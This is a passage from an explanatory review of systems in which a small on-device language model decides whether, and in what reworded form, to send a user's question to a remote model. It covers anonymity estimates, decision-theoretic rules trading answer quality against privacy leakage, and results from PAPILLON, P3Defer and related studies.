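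Li and colleagues accept that assuming independence often makes the estimated group too small, and argue that this errs on the side of caution. That is true for traits that tend to occur together, but for traits that rarely do, the estimated group is too large. If half the town's people are women, the calculation gives an estimate of 40 women among the 80 people in the trade. If there are really only two, a woman who mentions her trade is far easier to find than the estimate suggests.

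The number of people left is called *k*, after *k-anonymity*, an older standard for databases. A database meets the standard if nobody can tell any record apart from at least k − 1 others by traits such as age and gender. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, adapted the idea to ordinary text. Their system, BRANCH, has a language model do the following:

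1. Pick out the personal details and put them in an order for which statistics are likely to exist.
2. Decide which earlier details affect each later one.
3. Turn each detail into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, and answer it from what the model knows of population statistics.
4. Multiply the population n by the combined share p, so that k = np.

The second step does not assume that personal details are independent of each other. In one example, a woman mentions that she is autistic and has social anxiety. A model given an ordinary step-by-step prompt used 10%, the share of all people who have social anxiety, but Zheng and colleagues put the share among autistic people at 50%. That mistake alone makes k five times too small.

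With OpenAI's o3-mini, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the reference value in 72.6% of cases. Human annotators worked out the reference values from public statistics. A trained eight-billion-parameter model reached only 56.5%. This lower accuracy matters because a private system has to make the estimate before anything leaves the device. Repeating the estimate helps show when to trust it. In a test with GPT-4o, 86% of the estimates that varied little between runs were within the factor of five, compared with 49% of those that varied a lot.

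A k of 1 means someone who already knows the circumstances, such as a friend, could recognise the writer. Zheng and colleagues point out that a stranger on the internet might not be able to, because public databases are unlikely to hold most of these traits.

Li and colleagues added a cheaper version of this estimate to PAPILLON. GPT-5-mini estimates the population and the shares, and when it has too little information it falls back on 400 million, a figure for the world's English speakers. The system then converts k to a score:

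score = log₂(k) / log₂(400,000,000)

The logarithm keeps small groups distinguishable. A k of 1 scores 0, a k of 80 scores 0.22 and a k of 100,000 scores 0.58. Dividing k by 400 million instead would put all three close to zero.

Li and colleagues used their 166 requests to improve the instructions that PAPILLON gives its local model. An optimiser tried new instructions and kept those that led to good answers and high anonymity scores. They deliberately left leakage of listed identifiers out of the optimiser's target and measured it only afterwards, on PAPILLON's own test requests. The table shows results for three of the six local models, with all scores out of 100.

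| Local model | Answer quality | Listed identifiers leaked | Anonymity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2 → 67.4 | 29.1 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 → 82.8 | 24.9 → 35.8 | 96.0 → 94.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 → 79.7 | 35.1 → 66.5 | 93.7 → 89.4 |

Quality improved for five of the six models, but four of them leaked more identifiers than before. The anonymity score barely changed for most models, so it probably had little influence on which instructions the optimiser chose. Li and colleagues suggest that many rewritten questions contained nothing the estimator could use, in which case it would default to the full population and give a perfect score. They didn't measure how often that happened.

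High averages can also hide serious failures. If 19 questions score 100 and one identifies its writer exactly, the average is still 95. The estimator's instructions also exclude some of the most identifying details, including full addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, and keep only details that official statistics cover. That may explain how Qwen-2.5-7B leaked two-thirds of the listed identifiers and still scored 89. An anonymity score of this kind can therefore supplement a count of identifiers but can't replace it. Li and colleagues call their check of the estimator a sanity check and say they haven't calibrated it against real population figures.

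The tenant's letter scores well on this measure because, once the local model has replaced her details with blanks, an enormous number of people could have sent the question. The patient's question may also score well, which shows a weakness of the measure. If a million people take his drug, k is a million and the score is 0.70, but all of them probably have the same diagnosis. The operator can therefore infer his diagnosis without knowing which of the million he is. If he has an account with the operator under his own name, the operator also knows who he is.

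A full account of what a question reveals has to cover what a reader can learn about the user as well as whether the reader can identify him. Wang and colleagues try to protect task intent, or what the user is trying to do. Clues can also add up over several turns, which an estimate for a single question misses. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to give a mathematical guarantee that doesn't require guessing what the reader already knows.

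### When the private fact is the question

The patient's drug passes the need-to-know test because the answer depends on it, but it may also be the fact he most wants to hide. The test gives the least protection when the answer depends most on a sensitive fact, which is common in medical, legal and family questions.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks how to tell a partner about a father's schizophrenia, and mentions being between jobs and living on savings. The trained rewriter removed the details about work and savings but kept the diagnosis. This passes the need-to-know test, but the diagnosis is the father's private information, and nothing in the request suggests that he agreed to share it.

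Defenders of the test can reply that the information the remote model needs depends on the local model's question. The patient's phone could request a list of everything that interacts with the new medicine and look for his drug in it. The remote model would then not need the drug's name, but the local model would have to search a long list reliably. The phone could instead name a broad class of drugs, although the class may reveal the diagnosis just as clearly.

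In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) also ask how much information is enough for the purpose. They had seven models write replies for users in 792 invented situations, such as asking a manager for time off to attend a job interview. Another model, playing the recipient, then asked two natural follow-up questions. The follow-up exchange made an adversary more likely to guess the exact private fact. The rate of exact guesses rose by 11.8 percentage points on average when the replies had put the fact in vaguer terms, but by only 3.9 points when they had replaced it with a plausible invention. The adversary saw a conversation between two people, so the figures may not carry over to a remote model that is solving a problem. An invented sum and employer would do no harm in the tenant's question, since the local model can put the real ones back, but an invented drug in the patient's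 question would produce an answer about the wrong drug.

Another reply is that task necessity is only a small part of contextual integrity. The patient tells his pharmacist about the drug because she needs to know and has a duty to keep it confidential. An operator that may store his question and train on it hasn't promised confidentiality, so under the full theory the flow of information could be wrong even though the task requires it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their two lists oversimplify norms that depend on roles and purposes. This reply defends Nissenbaum's theory but not the test. To apply the theory, the local model would need information about what the operator does with the text it receives, and rewording the question can't change what the operator does.

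A question about two drugs doesn't by itself reveal who takes them. A nurse, a student or a worried daughter might ask the same thing, and the local model can leave out the words "I take". This helps if the operator can't connect the question to a person. But if the patient has an account and has asked about HIV clinics before, the operator would probably guess that the drug is his.

Finally, a defender can say that the need-to-know test only limits what a question may contain, and that the user can still choose not to send it. The patient can accept a vaguer answer from his phone or ring the pharmacist. This seems right, but it means that passing the test is not a reason to send a question. The patient still has to decide whether the answer is worth the disclosure, and the test doesn't help him do that.

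### Who sets the norm

Any rule about appropriate disclosure depends on someone deciding what is appropriate. In DelegateCI-Bench, the developers decided this through their table, with help from two language models. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes tests that take their norms from court decisions or from HIPAA, the American law on health privacy. Those norms have clear authority, but a law on health records can't settle whether a tenant's phone should tell a remote model about her debt.

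Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyAlign* that developers can't do without human judgement because it partly defines what a privacy violation is. They asked 599 people to compare messages that AI assistants had written. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked something sensitive. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.558, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed nearly as often, 75.8% of the time, on whether the message left out something the task needed, but the adjusted figure was only 0.120. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low adjusted figure largely to how rarely people marked anything as missing, which makes chance agreement high.

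Other studies found more disagreement. Wu and colleagues had 94 Americans rate replies by GPT-5 in 90 situations involving private information, and at least five people rated each situation. Their agreement was 0.36 on a similar scale. In every situation, the raters disagreed about both how sensitive the information was and how willing they would be to share it with a language model. In one case, the model had put children's names in a message to a childcare network. Three people thought this broke privacy norms, and two found it acceptable because the names were relevant to the request.

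Language models agree with each other much more than people do. The five models that Wu and colleagues tested had an agreement score of 0.78, but their ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's average ratings (0.24 to 0.68). One model found no sensitive financial data in a situation that included credit card details.

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, reached a more favourable result. They asked 677 people and 13 models to rate how private 250 texts were. People again agreed poorly with one another, at 0.39, but many models came close to the average human rating. The models tended to rate texts as somewhat more private than people did. Part of the difference in results may come from the number of raters. This study had about 55 for each text, while an average over five or six people varies a good deal by chance. Rating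 a text is also a simpler task than judging whether a reply was appropriate.

People differ so much that even a model that matched the average perfectly would be wrong for many users. The models that fit on a phone are also the least dependable at judging what is private. Meisenbacher and colleagues found agreement of 0.83 between two models with 12 and 70 billion parameters, 0.55 between two with three and four billion, and 0.13 between two with one billion. With agreement that low, what counts as private would depend mostly on which small model the phone used.

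A model can also break a privacy norm that it represents internally. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B clearly distinguish appropriate from inappropriate sharing, yet the model disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play situations. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations in which models shared information with people entitled to it, but also with people who weren't.

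Leaving everything to the user also has problems. Xiao and colleagues note that people routinely overshare when they write to language models, so a user's first draft is a poor guide to what she would choose to share on reflection. Asking her about every detail would be tiresome. A phone could instead remove non-essential details automatically and ask its owner only about details that are both sensitive and essential. It would then ask the patient before sending the name of his drug, provided that the small model had classified the name as sensitive.

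## When a consultation is worth its privacy cost

Suppose the patient's phone has determined that it needs help and that the name of his HIV drug is both sensitive and essential. It must still decide whether a better answer is worth disclosing the name. Decision theory's standard method for this comparison starts with how much the reply would improve the final decision.

### The value of a reply

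R. A. Howard developed this idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Information is worth as much as it is expected to improve a later choice. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a procedure for language models that can question their users. The model first estimates V, the expected value of the best action it could take now. For each question it might ask, it lists the possible answers, estimates how likely each one is, and works out the value of the best action after each. The average of these values, weighted by likelihood, is V_post. Then

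value of asking = V_post − V

The model picks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and asks nothing if no question is worth its cost.

Suppose the patient's phone must answer "safe" or "not safe" and gives "not safe" a 0.60 chance of being correct. If the remote model sees the drug's name and is right 95% of the time, the phone should adopt its reply. This raises the phone's chance of being right from 0.60 to 0.95, so the reply is worth 0.35. If the question mentions only "other medicines", the remote model might be right 55% of the time. A reply of "not safe" would then raise the phone's estimate for "not safe" to 0.65, and a reply of "safe" would lower it to 0.55. The phone should answer "not safe" in both cases, so the reply is worth nothing.

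Consulting a remote model can make the answer worse if the local model is too weak to recognise which replies to ignore. In theory, information never has negative value, but only because the receiver can ignore it. If the local model simply copied the second remote model, it would be right 55% of the time instead of 60%. A rule for delegation should therefore use the chance that the final answer is right, including any mistakes the local model makes with the reply.

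### One rule for whether and what to ask

For each possible wording of the question, the local model can calculate

score = (chance of being right after asking) − (chance of being right alone) − cost of the call − price × leakage

The small model sends the wording with the highest score, or answers alone if no score is above zero. The *price* is the largest drop in the chance of a right answer that the user would accept to avoid one unit of leakage. At a price of 0.3, the user would accept a drop of 30 percentage points to avoid a leakage of 1.

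In this invented example, the local model alone has a 0.60 chance of being right, and a call costs 0.02.

| Wording | Chance right after asking | Leakage | Score at price 0.1 | Score at price 0.3 | Score at price 1.2 | Score at price 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 0.95 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | −0.87 | −2.67 |
| Redacted | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| Abstract | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
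| Best choice | | | full | redacted | abstract | answer alone |

Sending the full question is best when the weight on privacy loss is below 0.125. The redacted question is best from 0.125 to 1, and the abstract one from 1 to 1.6. Above 1.6, the local model should answer alone.

Whether to ask and what to ask are therefore one decision, and a system that separates them will make mistakes. At a price of 0.5, the full question scores −0.17, so a phone that considered only that wording would answer alone, even though the redacted question scores 0.13. At a price of 3, a phone makes the opposite mistake if it first decides to ask because the remote model is much better, and then looks for the least revealing wording. It sends the abstract question, which scores −0.07, instead of answering alone.

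The decision also depends on how much a correct answer is worth. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game. If a right answer in the example above were worth 10 instead of 1, the redacted question would score 2.5 − 0.02 − 0.6 = 1.88 even at a price of 3, and it would be the best choice. So someone can reasonably refuse to reveal anything for help with a letter and still reveal a diagnosis to check whether a combination of drugs is dangerous.

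### Estimating the price

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, applied a similar rule to web search. A search engine can better predict which page someone wants if it knows a little about her, such as her age group. They looked for the set of attributes A with the highest value of

F(A) = U(A) − λC(A)

U is the reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about which page the user will choose. C is the privacy cost, which combines how easily the attributes identify the user with how sensitive people consider each attribute. λ is the weight given to C.

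Each new attribute a system collects tends to add less utility (U) and more privacy cost (C) than the one before. Krause and Horvitz capture the rise in C by measuring identifiability as the chance that someone who guesses the most likely person is right. They argue against a logarithmic measure because it gives the same weight to any halving of the number of candidates. Learning a person's gender would count as about one bit whether there were a billion candidates or two, even though it identifies the person only in the second case.

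The choice of privacy measure matters a great deal for the man who asked about sick pay. His trade cuts the number of candidates from 40,000 to 80, his age group cuts it to eight, and his condition cuts it to one. On a logarithmic scale, the trade reveals the most, at 9 bits, against about 3 bits for each of the others. But the trade raises the chance of guessing correctly who he is by only 0.012, while the age group raises it by 0.11 and the condition by 0.875. The anonymity score that Li and colleagues use is logarithmic, so a fixed penalty per unit of that score would penalize the trade most and the condition least, even though the condition is the detail that identifies him.

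Krause and Horvitz tested their method on 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers and estimated λ from a separate survey, distributed within Microsoft, that received 1,451 responses. More than half the respondents would share each attribute on the list if doing so doubled search performance, with the lowest figure, 52.6%, for whether they had children. Respondents also rated how sensitive it would be to share their location at different levels of detail, and said how much search would have to improve before they shared information of a given sensitivity. Krause and Horvitz converted these answers into the same units as U by counting a doubling of performance as one bit. The converted answers best matched the privacy costs they had calculated from the search log when λ was about 5.12.

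At that setting, the algorithm chose seven attributes, including how often the person searched and whether they had made the same search before. These provided about 1.4 bits of benefit, for an overall score of 0.83. Even with a much larger set, the benefit levelled off at 1.92 bits. Sharing all the demographic attributes scored 0.3. Sharing every topic of interest scored −1.73, probably because a full profile of interests often matched only one person. The algorithm first picked occupation but later dropped it, because people considered it sensitive and the other attributes already provided most of its benefit.

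The 5.12 figure applies to bits of uncertainty about search results, so a phone can't use it to weigh wrong answers against loss of privacy. The survey also described a low-risk case in which the search engine would use the information for one search and then discard it. People would presumably want more in return from an operator that may store everything.

Krause and Horvitz also warn that an observer can combine details from separate requests. A system that chooses what to share anew for each request may reveal less in each one, but different details each time. The leakage in the joint rule should therefore be the information a new question adds to what the operator has already received.

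### Predicting the damage from redaction

The joint rule needs the chance of a right answer for each wording before the phone sends anything. Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, built a predictor for this. Their system protects a document by randomly replacing words and parts of words, with a setting that controls the amount of noise. It then works as follows:

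1. A local model of at most one billion parameters does the task, such as a summary, on both the original document and the altered one.
2. The system measures how close in meaning the altered document and the two results are to the original.
3. A small statistical model uses these similarities and the noise setting to predict how close the remote model's result would be.
4. If the prediction is good enough, the system sends the altered document. Otherwise, the user gets the local model's result from the original.

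The noise setting alone predicts the damage poorly. At one setting, the summaries' similarity was below 0.25 for a fifth of the news articles tested and above 0.62 for another fifth. The table shows how often the prediction was off by more than 0.1 when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the remote model.

| Information used for the prediction | Translation into French | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Noise setting only | 61% | 30% |
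| Also the local model's results | 24% | 20% |
| The same, after the local model corrects the altered text | 8% | 14% |

The last row isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the correction also changes the text that the remote model receives, which may make that model's performance easier to predict. The second row is a fairer test and still shows a large improvement for translation. With a different way of generating the noise, predictions based on the noise setting alone were much better for translation, with 23% off by more than 0.1. Adding the local model's results cut that to 8%.

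This predictor wouldn't help the patient. It has to judge a result without knowing the right answer, which it can do for summaries and translations by measuring their similarity to the original text. Carpentier and colleagues say that answers to questions are much harder to judge this way. For questions like the patient's, the phone would still need a predictor trained on how well the remote model has answered rewritten questions.

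Such a record might not apply to other tasks or remote models. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing identifying details hurt the stronger models most. Removing them also made performance collapse on a test that relied on retrieved documents, but improved most models' scores on a test of truthfulness. *Tau-Eval* (2025) compared several general measures of how much useful content survives anonymisation, and found that none consistently matched the actual loss across tasks.

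An answer can also score lower without being wrong. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model preferred answers to the original requests about 75% to 80% of the time, in tests with 20 to 50 examples. It may have preferred some of them only because they were more specific. A letter with blanks would still work for the tenant, since her phone can fill them in, but a judge model might rate it lower.

### Cascades that take privacy into account

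The objective of an ordinary cascade, such as the one in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), combines the chance of an error, the computing cost and the chance that the system declines to answer. It does not include the leakage of private data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning*, add privacy. In their system, P3Defer, the local model drafts an answer and a trained component chooses one of three actions: return the draft, send the question unchanged, or mask its private words and send the rest. They train this component by reinforcement learning, with the reward

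quality of the final answer + λ × privacy score

The masking relies on a list of private words compiled in advance. The system compares the spelling of each word in the question with the list and replaces any word that closely matches an entry.

Zhang and colleagues paired a local model of two billion parameters with a remote one of seven billion. The table compares P3Defer with a local model that they only prompted with a few examples to decide when to consult the remote one. Quality is accuracy for maths and overlap with a reference summary for the other two tasks.

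| Task | Method | Questions sent | Sent questions with nothing private | Private words leaked | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Prompted model | 100% | 28.1% | 95.1% | 52.9 |
| School maths | P3Defer | 66.4% | 92.6% | 20.1% | 56.0 |
| Summaries of health questions | Prompted model | 96.2% | 26.1% | 97.6% | 62.0 |
| Summaries of health questions | P3Defer | 69.7% | 88.4% | 23.9% | 63.9 |
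| Summaries of emails | Prompted model | 100% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 56.5 |
| Summaries of emails | P3Defer | 44.7% | 94.6% | 16.3% | 61.2 |

Of the questions that contained private information, the prompted model recognised only 44% in maths and 43% in health, while P3Defer recognised about 89% in both. Much of the reduction in leakage came from the list, which worked far better than having the local model rewrite the question. But the list is fixed, so it can miss new names and synonyms. P3Defer also has only one masked version of each question, so it can't choose between a redacted and an abstract wording, which the joint rule requires.

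*Empowering Edge Agents* (2026) tests longer tasks and measures task success, cloud use and privacy exposure together. If a system chose at random which work to hand over, its average results would fall on a straight line between working entirely on the device and working entirely in the cloud. Some combinations of local and remote models did better than that line, so choosing carefully which work to hand over can improve results.

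The choice of whether to consult a larger model can itself give clues about what someone asked, even in a log that shows only which model answered. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) examined RouteLLM, a router designed to save money, at a setting where it sends half of all requests to the stronger model. Medical requests reached that model 31 percentage points less often than comparable requests, though this figure is from an exploratory analysis in which a language model labelled the topics. At least six of the eleven services in the study allow logs that link the caller to the model that answered but leave out the text.

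A phone that answers alone creates no such record with the operator. When it sends a question, an operator that knows the deferral rule can infer that the question passed the rule's tests. Carpentier and colleagues give an extreme case in which the user's text is a single word and the only version good enough to send is the word itself. The operator could then guess that it had received the original.

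### Disclosures that should have no price

The patient may feel that no improvement in an answer could justify telling a company that he has HIV. The joint rule can't express this with a finite weight on leakage, because a large enough benefit will always outweigh the leakage. Any weight above 1 blocks a leakage of 1 when a right answer is worth 1, but the same weight may not be enough when a right answer is worth 10.

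Small disclosures can also add up. At a price of 1.2, the abstract question scores 0.02, so it is worth sending. If the phone sends 20 such questions about different facts, the total leakage reaches 1, yet the rule would have rejected a single question with that much leakage at the same price.

A fixed budget prevents this. One version of Krause and Horvitz's method maximises U(A) while keeping C(A) at or below a limit B. With a limit of 0.2 for the whole transcript, the phone in the example could send one redacted question or four abstract ones. A budget can also select a wording that no price would. Suppose a fourth wording has a 0.73 chance of success and a leakage of 0.1. It's the best wording within a budget of 0.1, but at every price either the redacted question or the abstract one scores higher.

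Some organisations forbid any personal data from leaving a device, and *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) treats systems for such settings as a separate category. A phone could combine all three approaches. It would reject wordings that contain forbidden details, then those that exceed the privacy budget, and choose among the rest by weighing the loss of privacy against the benefit of a better answer. Prohibition seems especially suitable for other people's secrets, because the user who asked how to discuss a father's schizophrenia can't decide for him how much privacy a better answer is worth.

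If the patient's phone is prohibited from ever sending the name of his drug, he is left with an answer that has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer could harm him. This is a good reason to let him lift the prohibition himself, but not to let the phone override it with a calculation. Prohibition also works only for details that the software recognises, and the prompted model in Zhang and colleagues' tests missed more than half of the private questions.

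### Unknown prices and poor estimates

Few people could put a number on the weight they give to privacy. In the worked example, a rough estimate is often enough, because the redacted question is the best choice at any weight from 0.125 to 1. Large errors are more serious, and setting the weight too low is worse than setting it too high. If the true weight is 3 and the phone uses 0.1, it sends the full question and scores −2.67. If the true weight is 0.1 and the phone uses 3, it answers alone and misses a possible gain of 0.23. It can also correct the second mistake by asking later, but it can't take back a disclosure.

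A phone that is unsure of the price should use the average of the possible prices, weighted by how likely each is, because the score falls linearly as the price rises. If 0.1 and 3 are equally likely, the average is 1.55. At that price, the abstract question has the highest score, though it is only 0.0025.

A weak model may also misjudge its own chance of success, the benefit of asking and how much private data asking would leak. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses estimates of quality and cost to choose the next model in a cascade. The method is proven optimal only for the estimates it receives, and the joint rule has the same limitation.

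An error in the local model's estimate of its own ability changes every wording's score by the same amount. The same wording still ranks first, but the error can stop the phone from consulting the larger model. Suppose the local model in the example estimates its chance of being right alone at 0.85 instead of 0.60. At a price of 0.3, every wording then has a negative score, and the phone misses a gain of 0.17.

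Errors about leakage are more dangerous because they affect the ranking. When a phone compares many wordings, the one with the highest score is likely to be one whose leakage it has underestimated. If the redacted question's true leakage is 0.8, its score falls from 0.17 to −0.01 when leakage is weighted at 0.3. Tuning a model's instructions for better answers doesn't necessarily reduce leakage, since most of the models that Li and colleagues tuned this way leaked more than before.

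The local model can leave some of the estimates to other software. A separate predictor can estimate success from past results, and an ordinary program can check for names and account numbers. The phone can also require a safety margin, such as asking only when the score is above 0.05. With that margin, it would no longer send the abstract question at a price of 1.2.

### Asking the user first

The user can supply missing facts, state a preference or give permission, and the phone can keep her reply from the operator. In the earlier case, prices of 0.1 and 3 were equally likely. If the phone asks her which is correct, it can send the full question at the low price, scoring 0.23, and answer alone at the high one, scoring 0. The average is 0.115, compared with 0.0025 if it doesn't ask her. Asking her is therefore worth about 0.11, minus the penalty for interrupting her.

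Dong and colleagues tested this kind of calculation on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed animal guessing and diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. However, they used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much stronger than a model on a phone. They also set the penalty themselves, whereas a real phone would have to estimate how much each interruption bothers its owner.

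An assistant can also act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of acting first with that of asking, including the effort of both the question and the answer. Acting first works well for the tone of the tenant's letter, since she can edit the draft, but badly for a disclosure, because the operator already has the text by the time she objects.

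*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive value if the answer can't change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its possible actions. A request for consent can change what the phone is allowed to do, but if the user taps "allow" every time, asking achieves almost nothing and still interrupts her. The phone should therefore ask for consent only when the answer is in doubt and the disclosure matters.

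The request should also show the exact wording the phone would send. The patient could see that naming his drug would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 95% but would probably reveal his HIV status. He might also notice that the question leaves out his kidney disease.

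## Rewriting the question to reveal less

A phone's local model has to write both a redacted question and an abstract one before the phone can choose between them. Hartmann and colleagues ran one of the early tests of this at Google in 2024. Their local model could send only one message, and the remote model replied with worked examples instead of an answer. The local model read eight of these examples and then solved the user's problem itself. This relies on *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a method from examples in its input without further training.

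In the experiments, the local model sent the remote model three kinds of message. In the first, it described the type of problem, and the remote model made up examples and solved them. A puzzle about how many of Jana's puppies are Pomeranians became a "division and ratios problem involving percentages". In the second, the local model invented similar problems for the remote model to solve, so the puppies became red and blue marbles in a bag. In the third, it kept the problem but changed the names, numbers and other details. Raul, who had $87 and bought eight comics at $4 each, became Emily, who had $92 and bought four ice creams at $3 each.

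The table gives the results on school maths problems for Gemini Nano-2, the model that fits on a phone. Scores are percentages of the remote model's score, so 55.9% means the local model got 49.1% of the problems right.

| Message sent | Score | Entity leak | Mapping leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | – | – |
| None, but with eight correct examples of other problems | 34.9% | – | – |
| Description | 36.7% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
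| Invented problems | 45.6% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Invented problems, each based on two originals | 45.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Invented problems, each based on four originals | 40.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Original with details swapped | 55.9% | 1.2% | 53.8% |

The *entity leak* is the share of names, numbers and similar details left in the message. The *mapping leak* is how often the remote side, given a complete original, picks out its message from 100. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time. To make the attack as strong as possible, Hartmann and colleagues let the remote side use the local model to score how likely each message was as a continuation of the original, then choose the likeliest.

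### Why the closest wording helped most

A worked example helps most when the same steps solve both problems. Emily's problem takes one multiplication and one subtraction, like Raul's, so the local model can follow the solution line by line with its own numbers. The marble problem also involves fractions, but its steps differ from the puppy problem's. Compared with the eight examples of other problems, the swapped ones cut calculation errors from 42.8% to 26.8% of answers and flawed reasoning from 13.8% to 8.1%. The share of answers that used the wrong information rose slightly, from 5.3% to 6.5%, probably because the local model confused its own problem with the similar ones.

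The gap was even wider in translation from English into Basque, where swapping scored 91.0% and inventing new sentences scored 74.8%. The local model turned a sentence about Tom buying three dozen eggs into one about Jane buying five dozen apples. A translation of the second sentence supplies most of the grammar for the first.

The shared structure that makes an example useful also lets the remote side match it to the original. More distinctive originals are easier to match. The mapping leak for swapped messages was 2.9% in translation and 3.2% for commands to a digital assistant, but 43.3% for a set of statements with more distinctive wording.

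The mapping leak of 53.8% measures how well someone who already has a text can tell that the user asked about it. It doesn't mean that the remote side could reconstruct half the problems, because the test gave it the original. For example, an employer with a copy of an employee's email could learn from the operator's records that the employee had asked about it. Someone who has never seen the email would learn much less from the swapped version.

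Descriptions leaked the most names and numbers, although they should have been the most abstract. When the local model couldn't summarise a problem, it retold it instead. One description kept both names in a question about how many red roses Fred must deliver to appease Sandra. Even Gemini Pro, a much stronger local model, did worse with descriptions (78.6%) than alone (85.4%), while swapping raised its score to 98.3%. Swapping names and numbers takes less understanding than describing a problem's type, because a model can do it almost word by word.

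Swapping can also produce a question that makes no sense. In another version of Raul's problem, the question is how much Olivia has left from $222 after buying 28 dogs at $15 each, which would cost $420.

Basing each invented problem on two originals roughly halved both leaks in maths without lowering the score. On the other three tasks, it lowered the score by two to seven points. A phone can use this method only if its owner has two similar problems at the same time.

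Hartmann and colleagues also tested whether the local model could copy the remote model's answer. They told the local model to change the question's details without changing the answer, which in maths meant keeping the numbers. It scored 9.4%, slightly worse than working alone, because it rarely managed to write such a question. They point out that copying wouldn't protect privacy in translation anyway, because the remote model can only give the right translation if it receives the content of the private sentence.

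These methods suit the tenant, whose phone can learn from letters for other tenants. The patient needs a fact about one particular pair of drugs, so worked examples that teach a method don't help him.

### PAPILLON's two steps

Most chatbot requests don't come in sets that share a method, so PAPILLON has the remote model answer the rewritten question directly. The local model first writes that question, then combines the remote model's answer with the original request.

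This works well when the private details only need to go into the finished text. One user wanted a sales call script that included his name and his courier company's name. The local model sent the remote model a request for a general script of up to a minute, and the remote model wrote one with blanks. The local model then filled in the blanks and adapted the script to courier services.

Li and colleagues tested PAPILLON on PUPA, a set of 901 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They chose requests that involved job and visa applications, financial and company matters, or emails and messages that the user had pasted in. They took 237 of the requests from conversations that an earlier study had sorted with GPT-4, and used GPT-4o-mini to select the other 664. They then had a language model discard requests that depended on earlier messages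 and black out the private details. The blacked-out words became the list of private items, about three per request. The three categories contain mostly explicit details such as names and employers, so PUPA provides little evidence about harder cases such as medical conditions.

They used 300 of the requests to improve the instructions for both steps. A program repeatedly proposed new instructions, tried them on small batches of requests, and kept the ones with the highest value of

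(quality − leakage + well-formedness) / 2

Quality is 1 if the final answer is at least as good as the one the user got from ChatGPT, and 0 otherwise. Leakage runs from 0 to 1, and well-formedness is 1 if the rewritten question is a usable request. Leaking every item therefore lowers the value as much as a bad answer does, equivalent to a leakage weight of 1 in the joint rule. The winning instruction for the first step was for the local model to replace specific details with general ones while keeping the essence of the request.

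The results below are for the 237 requests that Li and colleagues kept for testing. The local model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the remote model was GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Answers of at least equal quality | Private items leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, original requests | 88.2% | 100% |
| Remote model, private details blacked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON, first instructions | 71.8% | 17.4% |
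| PAPILLON, improved instructions | 85.5% | 7.5% |

The most important baseline is the 81.5% that the local model scored on its own. Consulting the remote model with the first instructions scored ten points lower, and blacking out the details also did worse than the local model alone. With the improved instructions, consulting the remote model scored four points higher than the local model alone, a gain of nine or ten requests out of 237. The judge that produced these scores agreed with people only 65% to 71% of the time, so the gain may be real but is far from certain.

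If it is real, it corresponds to a gain of 0.04 for a leakage of 0.075. By the joint rule, the gain is worth the leakage only if the user counts one unit of leakage as less than about 0.53 units of gain, even when the call costs nothing.

Much of PAPILLON's quality seems to come from the local model. When Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the remote model, PAPILLON scored 83.8%, even though GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.3% by itself on the original requests. Switching to GPT-4-turbo, which scored 91.0% by itself, raised PAPILLON's score only to 87.4%.

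Results also varied widely between local models. Better instructions raised the quality of a one-billion-parameter model from 41.2% to 58.0%, but raised its leakage from 27.8% to 39.3%. Mistral-Small, with 22 billion parameters, matched Llama's quality, but its leakage was 27.4%. It tended to hide people's names more often than nationalities and company names, and to hide what users wrote about themselves more often than details in a text to translate.

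Some of PAPILLON's failures involved no leakage. In one case, a user asked for a rewrite of an email saying that the cheapest and quickest way to collect some equipment was to send an Uber. The local model instead asked the remote model about good ways to ship sensitive electronics. The reply covered carriers and packaging, and the finished email recommended FedEx or UPS instead of an Uber.

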